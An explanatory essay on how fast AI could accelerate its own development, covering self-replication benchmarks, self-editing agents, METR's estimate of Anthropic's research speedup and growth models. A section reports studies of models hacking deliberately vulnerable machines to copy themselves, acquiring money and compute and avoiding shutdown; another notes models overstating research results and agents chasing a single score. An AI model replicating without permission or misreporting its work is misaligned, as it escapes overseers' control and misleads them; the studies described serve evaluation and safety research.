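Here x lists each industry's output, Ax is what all the industries use up in producing it, and gBx is the equipment and buildings they must add to grow at rate g. The fastest growth rate is the highest g that some mix of industries can sustain, and the doubling time is ln 2/g.

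| Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Full automation, nearly all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at present costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Binder argues that economies grow far more slowly now because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Robots would remove that limit. The calculation assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore operate robots. It also assumes American production methods from 2017, with no new technology. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the economy could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

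The robots and chips needed for automation would be a small share of output, and Binder finds that growth would hardly slow if they cost ten times as much. But a cheap part, like a light one, can still halt production if nobody can make enough of it. The calculation includes building chip plants, but it assumes that each new plant can be built with the same inputs as the last, which requires AI to master the unwritten knowledge of the people who run these plants.

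The annual doubling also applies only once the economy is fully automated. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after such AI appears, because there are few robots to begin with and few machine tools for making more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Denain and Rivière look at that early period and assume that people still manage and staff the factories. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months from a tiny base. Robotic arms are a mature product. Companies made 570,000 of them in 2025, and output doubles about every eight years. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids jumped at the end of 2027, companies could clearly be making 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. New factories would take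 six to nine months to build in China and often over two years in the West.

These estimates are compatible, because growth could start slowly and then speed up as robots took over the work. But neither is evidence that a 100-tonne factory could be self-sufficient. Binder's economy can make everything it is made of because it includes a whole country's range of industries.

### Software copies and the computers they need

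A program is far easier to copy than a factory, but the copy needs a computer to run on. To spread without permission, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that training produces), find a powerful enough computer, pay for it or gain access some other way, and keep people from shutting the copy down.

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks that cover these abilities, and its paper *RepliBench* reports uneven results.

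| Ability | Result |
|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computers | Strong at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at getting money from simulated people; failure at identity checks |
| Obtaining the model's weights | Weak against realistic security |
| Running a copy on another computer | Weak at setting up a reliable copy from scratch |
| Keeping the copy running | Weak |

The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 on their hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded on 7% of independent attempts would score above 50%, so these scores do not show that the best model usually succeeded.

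Later models did better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and two models passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, than at installing copies and keeping them running. Completing all the stages in a row is also harder than doing well at each separately. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

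*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence in May 2026 on deliberately vulnerable computers. The published success rates exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part, but the last column below counts them as failures.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
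| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, a model whose developer publishes its weights. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and some of those copies made more copies.

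The jump from 6% to 81% in nine months is strong evidence that AI models are quickly getting better at this kind of work, but weaker evidence about what would happen outside a laboratory. Each target had one fairly easy weakness and no other defences, and the researchers had already provided computers with suitable chips. They had also instructed the models to replicate, so the scores don't measure how likely models are to try it without being told to.

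The hardware requirement is an obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two of Nvidia's H100 chips in the experiment. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, a single copy would need about $35,000 a year. It would have to earn or steal that money, or avoid paying by using someone else's machine. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed only one older chip, so the cost falls as small models improve. The most capable models usually need more chips, and their developers guard the weights.

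Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, while NASA's planned factory would have taken a year to make one. But each copy needs a computer to run on. Once the available computers are occupied, the number of copies can grow no faster than the supply of chips, which still depends on factories that people run.

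## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The number of chips limits how many copies of an AI system can run, but the system can help write better software for existing chips. Measurements of how much AI speeds up this work look hard to reconcile. One of Anthropic's models made some training code run 52 times as fast. When models from Anthropic and other companies tried to invent a training method on their own, the best achieved 15% of the gain that people had. Anthropic as a whole seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

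### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will improve its expected results. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one before capable language models arrived. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests each change instead of requiring a proof. It produces successive generations of coding agents, each of which is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands.

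1. The system starts an archive containing one simple agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
3. The parent studies records of tasks it failed, decides on a change to its own code and writes a new version of itself.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.
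5. The system goes back to step 2.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a change that brings no benefit at first may help a later descendant.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began to write several solutions and choose among them.

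The language model inside the agents, the tests, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents all stayed the same, so all the improvement was in the harness, the software around the model. Better models have brought larger gains. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years.

Only part of the gain seems to have come from agents becoming better at improving agents. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the editing, the best result was 39%. Trial and error with a fixed editor therefore explains about 19 of the 30 points, and letting the agents edit themselves added about 11.

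Later systems changed parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a parent by the success of all its descendants, not just by its own score. Hyperagents (2026) goes furthest by combining the agent and the procedure that modifies it into one program, all of which the agent can rewrite.

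Hyperagents did about as well as its predecessor at programming, but it also works on other tasks. Its accuracy at predicting whether reviewers would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 71%. Its score at designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. Random guessing would predict reviewers' decisions with better than 0% accuracy, so the first agent may have failed to answer in the required form, in which case part of the gain came from fixing a trivial problem.

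Hyperagents still uses a fixed language model and fixed tests. Unlike a company that trains a new model, these programs cannot change the model itself, so they are better evidence that self-editing can work than of how fast AI research is progressing.

### Tasks with a score to beat

Anthropic tests every model it releases on a task that is closer to its own work. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

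Anthropic warns against treating 52 as the speed-up for real training. The result depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and a company's engineers have usually removed much of it from code that is expensive to run. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started with the same code. In under a year, the models' results went from slightly below the skilled person's to far above it.

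In a more open exercise, also published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak one's answers, including the wrong ones. If the strong model then scores P, the result is the share of a gap,

(P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

where P_weak is the weak model's own score and P_strong is what the strong model scores when it learns from correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a score of 70% would recover half the gap.

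The AI agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The agents ran for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working normal hours would put in about 80. However, the agents' compute cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour, and a company can start more agents in minutes.

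More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent that tests many ideas against a single score will tend to find whatever raises that score. People designing a safety method care about the score only because they hope it predicts how well the method will work on large models.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and Anthropic compared Claude models with people on this. It took 129 moments from real working sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

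The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, which made it easier for the models to do better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is in ordinary research, and the answer matters a great deal. If a share q of decisions resembled the badly chosen ones and the rest resembled the strong ones, the models would win a fraction

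0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all comparisons. This passes one half only when q is above 68%. Unless researchers go wrong about two times in three, then, these figures suggest they still choose better than the models overall.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence. With 129 moments, chance would typically shift each figure by about four points, so the models probably improved, though by an uncertain amount. The judge was also a Claude model and might favour suggestions written in its own style.

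### Research without a set answer

An AI model can often repeat research that people have already done. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Original research is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The research group Epoch AI got around this by using a discovery that people had already made but the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had to invent their own technique that improved performance by as much, and they could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of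 computing time.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the gain from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models also wrote reports that overstated their results, which means a laboratory has to check every claimed discovery. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, even though they already had information about it.

These are early results about a single invention. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose the human technique for its success, while many capable researchers spent the same months on ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same assignment and budget might not have reached 100% either, so it would help to know how well people do at the same task.

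Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and let them pursue the questions in any direction. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Salvaggio cites this experiment against runaway self-improvement.

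In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues explain that they chose this design because most benchmarks use narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, which leaves out the difficult part of research. The alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, but its reviewers have too many papers to read and often disagree. The original authors know the question far better than those reviewers, but they also know their own answer and may judge a different approach harshly. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail.

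AI models can struggle even with ordinary work when nobody has turned it into a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How much faster individual researchers work

Most researchers at AI companies give AI models parts of a project rather than the whole project, and by the available measures they get more done.

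Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few notes and access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure setting, which would normally take two or three days.

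Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the true productivity gain is almost certainly less than eightfold. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, such as fixing old errors. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, calculates from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's overall effective output, if each line is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

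In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR ran a controlled experiment on experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June 2025. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the experiment shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

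METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the experiment stopped working. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. If those who gained most from AI stayed away, the measured benefit would be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have attracted different people. When a developer runs several agents at once, it is also hard to measure how long any one task took.

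Surveys that ask about AI's abilities have their own weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was inadequate.

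### METR's study of a whole laboratory

The relevant measure of self-improvement is how fast a company produces better models, which outsiders can rarely determine. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR try to estimate it. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test results, training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models.

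METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The basic idea is that a model with ability C should score, on a benchmark of difficulty D,

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results. METR then compared how fast the ability of Anthropic's best models had risen before and after October 2025.

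| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The alternative assumptions matter more because ability has no natural unit. If the hardest benchmarks are further apart in difficulty than they are in the index, recent models have improved more than their scores show, and the acceleration is larger. Models also get nearly full marks on more and more benchmarks, which makes the best models harder to tell apart.

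METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 times. Anthropic may have underestimated the ability of its earlier models, in which case its recent progress looks faster than it was and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to progress and 1.4 is too low.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the findings, reports that the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when Anthropic's newest internal models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

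METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and that other factors, perhaps including new staff, played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about it.

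Outsiders cannot check the judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since a list of what works would be valuable to a competitor, but it means the public has to take METR's word for some of the most important conclusions.

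METR's account is quite credible. It took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how much of its compute it used for safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Hong's results show that a model can lead an index based on such tasks and still fall short on ordinary office work. The doubling is therefore well supported, within wide limits, for tasks that someone can specify and grade, but much less certain for other tasks.

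### How a poor researcher can double a laboratory's pace

Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI can do alone, while METR measured what people and AI achieve together. An AI model that chooses bad hypotheses is a poor independent researcher, but it can still be very useful in a laboratory, where someone else chooses the hypotheses.

Suppose writing code and running experiments take up 60% of a research project, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the project then goes

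1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2 times as fast

even though AI contributes nothing to the choice of what to try. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more of them. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

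By the same arithmetic, individual speed-ups are larger than the company's. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait a week for available chips, and some of the extra experiments will not be very useful.

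In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in three steps from the company's pace to its researchers' pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, their growth has to more than double for total progress to double. It must rise 2.5 times if compute normally contributes half as much as methods do, and 3 times if the two contribute equally. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
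2. Researchers need compute to test methods as well as time to think of them. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on √(labour × compute). With the same compute, labour must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary increase may be about 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support for either number because the square root in the second step is a convenient assumption. With the square root, labour must rise about 6 times to increase the discovery of methods 2.5 times. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, it would have to rise only 4 times, and if it mattered half as much, about 16 times. The calculation does show that researchers could honestly report very large gains while the company's progress only doubled.

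Timing explains some of the remaining differences. Anthropic's next-step test used models from April or earlier, Epoch AI tested models that companies had released by the summer, and METR's figures include models that nobody outside Anthropic had used. Companies also run many more agents at once than an outside evaluator can afford.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's paraphrase of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the speedup, rather than growth in compute or some other input.

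Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

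METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had written in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's findings, thinks the company has already met that threshold.

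Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

Nobody involved seems to think the true figure is far from 2, but the two sides could agree on a number and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the company's fastest earlier sustained pace. If Anthropic had a fast period before AI made much difference, progress has to be even faster to meet the threshold. If AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the real acceleration is larger than METR's ratio. The policy also refers to overall progress, whereas the best measurements cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

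Cotra has the stronger case on the second condition. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and the policy requires only that this attribution be plausible. The first condition is much harder to decide, because the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be above or below 2.

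## Would faster research keep getting faster?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR estimates, the company may keep that pace, slow down again as good ideas run out, or speed up further because each better AI model does more of the research. Economists have long asked a similar question about technology in general. In their simplest model, research effort improves the technology, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

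### A model with one input

Let A be the level of AI software, defined so that when A doubles, a company can train an equally able model with half the compute. Let L be the amount of research labour. The yearly growth rate of A rises with labour and falls as the software gets better:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. If researchers get in each other's way, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve.

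While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L grows with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If L grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes twelve months. If λ is 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last, and the second takes about ten and a half months. If λ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and the second takes nearly fifteen months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take less than six years in the first case and about thirty in the second.

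The doubling times in the first case add up to a finite total of about 7.7 years, at which point the formula gives infinitely good software. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to make such a curve S-shaped well before then. Even without such frictions, the doubling time takes almost four years to halve, so someone watching the first two years could easily mistake the growth for ordinary progress.

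*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up even though nobody adds staff or chips. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that would become infinite in a finite time.

### What past progress says about returns

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, and it can be estimated from history. If software has improved at a steady rate, then the growth in research effort must have exactly offset ideas getting harder to find. The return to research then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If the ratio is above 1, AI researchers who multiplied as fast as software improved would more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

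In a 2025 report for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Eth and Davidson made this comparison, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. They found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. In their model, the first systems that could automate AI development could produce far better ones within months, even with fixed compute.

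The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one figure of a threefold yearly improvement in software, and others of two- to threefold yearly growth in staff at leading companies. If staff doubled each year, the return is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If staff tripled, it is exactly 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down.

Counting staff also leaves out computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more compute for their experiments.

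### When labour grows and chips do not

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that tasks were already waiting for compute, so a huge supply of extra thinking would not speed up research enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of models.

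Labour and compute are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a researcher with few chips might think longer, choose better tests, or learn the same thing from a smaller model. Labour and compute are complements if adding more of one soon stops helping without more of the other, as when a taxi firm with one car hires extra drivers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both possibilities. Research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

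F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters, and σ (sigma) measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to research effort if the two inputs have equal weight and a company adds labour but no compute.

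| Substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times | No limit |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| σ = 1/2 | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | 2 times |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law again, with labour as the half of the job that AI can speed up.

The next table comes from replacing L with F in the growth model. It shows how long each doubling of software eventually takes, as a multiple of the time the previous doubling took, when AI supplies the labour, the chips stay fixed and β is 1.

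| λ | Substitutes (σ above 1) | Borderline (σ = 1) | Complements (σ below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.57 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 2 |

The answer depends most on how easily labour can replace compute. With λ at 1.2, software progress keeps accelerating if labour can replace compute, but slows down if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1 or less. If the two are complements, progress on a fixed stock of chips can't keep accelerating, however high the return to research, because research effort hits a ceiling while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

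That ceiling can be very high, though. With σ at 0.9 and equal weights, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by 512. Progress would eventually slow, but perhaps only after it had changed the world. We therefore need to know how far σ is below 1, not just that it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how leading AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative cost of the two changed. Labour and compute are substitutes in one version of their calculation, but complements in another that allows for the growing size of experiments on leading models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

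Their analysis also covers only the period after AI can fully replace human researchers, as Whitfill explains. Before then, tasks that only people can do are a further bottleneck, which more chips cannot relieve.

### How strong the loop looks today

Cunningham and colleagues don't need to know σ because they measure the current strength of the whole loop. They break the loop into three links and multiply the strengths of those links.

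1. The return to research: how much faster software improves as research effort grows.
2. How much each gain in a model's ability adds to research effort.
3. How much each improvement in software adds to a model's ability.

If the product of the three links is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. They use 1 for the first link, assuming that software and research effort both triple each year. They use 6.5 for the third, because models have gained about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The second link must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

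The record so far falls short of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff were right in the spring of 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, each point added (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, to their productivity. The loop would then be a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Naam's estimate implies a much larger gap, with feedback that would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach the threshold.

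The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own speed. It also covers only the work that people do, and when experiments need chips, research effort grows by less than labour does. On the other hand, 9% is an average over all 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. In October, staff reported an average uplift of 12 times, which would come to 15.5% a point if it had taken the same 16 points. The models they were using by then had gained more than 16 points, so the true figure would be lower.

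The first link is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast software improves. The next table varies only that rate and still assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in software | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.37 | About 42% |
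| 2.5 times | First stage of training, leading models | 0.83 | About 18% |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1 | About 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.14 | About 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.1 | About 7% |

If the estimate in the last row is right, a gain of 9% a point is already enough, and the loop has been sustaining itself unnoticed. The first two rows suggest the opposite. They also show that software has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Once A passes T, further work on the software doesn't raise ability until someone adds chips.

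METR (2026), in a note published with the paper's first version in July, calls the calculation a very loose first draft and the second link, from better models to faster discovery, the most uncertain. The note finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This reading seems right, since a plausible change in one input could reverse the result.

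More compute could also keep the process going. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. It also depends on people outside the laboratories. For example, local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What a doubled pace implies

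Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of research takes 4 to 9 times the labour, or perhaps 10 by now, which shows how much the pace depends on how labour and compute combine. The estimate also implies that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce still grows at its old rate.

With a tenfold speedup, each researcher would in effect live through ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra stresses that this is a much larger change than giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work. If such gains compound, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

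The square root in Cotra's calculation corresponds to the σ = 1 row of the first table. If σ were 1/2, no amount of labour would be enough, because unlimited labour could only double research effort and the middle of Cotra's range requires companies to find better methods 2.5 times as fast. So if METR's doubling is real and AI labour caused most of it, labour and compute cannot be such strong complements, at least not yet. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

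But the same square root makes it harder for the gains to compound. If research effort grows only with the square root of labour and the chips stay fixed, a runaway requires a return to research above 2. Only the highest estimate in the table above is that large. So on Cotra's own assumption, the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year probably requires a fast-growing supply of chips as well as better software.

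The chips may already have contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became much faster would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, whereas METR guessed about 80%.

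Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Speeding up progress 2.5 times would take 5.3 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if compute rose by the same factor. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published the figures that would settle the question. If he is right, a legal limit on research compute would slow the acceleration considerably, which he counts in favour of such a limit.

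### Why speed alone is poor evidence

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and curves that rise toward infinity, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, accounted for it. A new technique can speed up progress for a while without any feedback from AI to AI research.

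Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical reason to distrust the curves. His model has a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/h

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and h is how quickly progress gets harder. Each gain leads to a larger one if R is above 1, and the effects die away if R is below 1.

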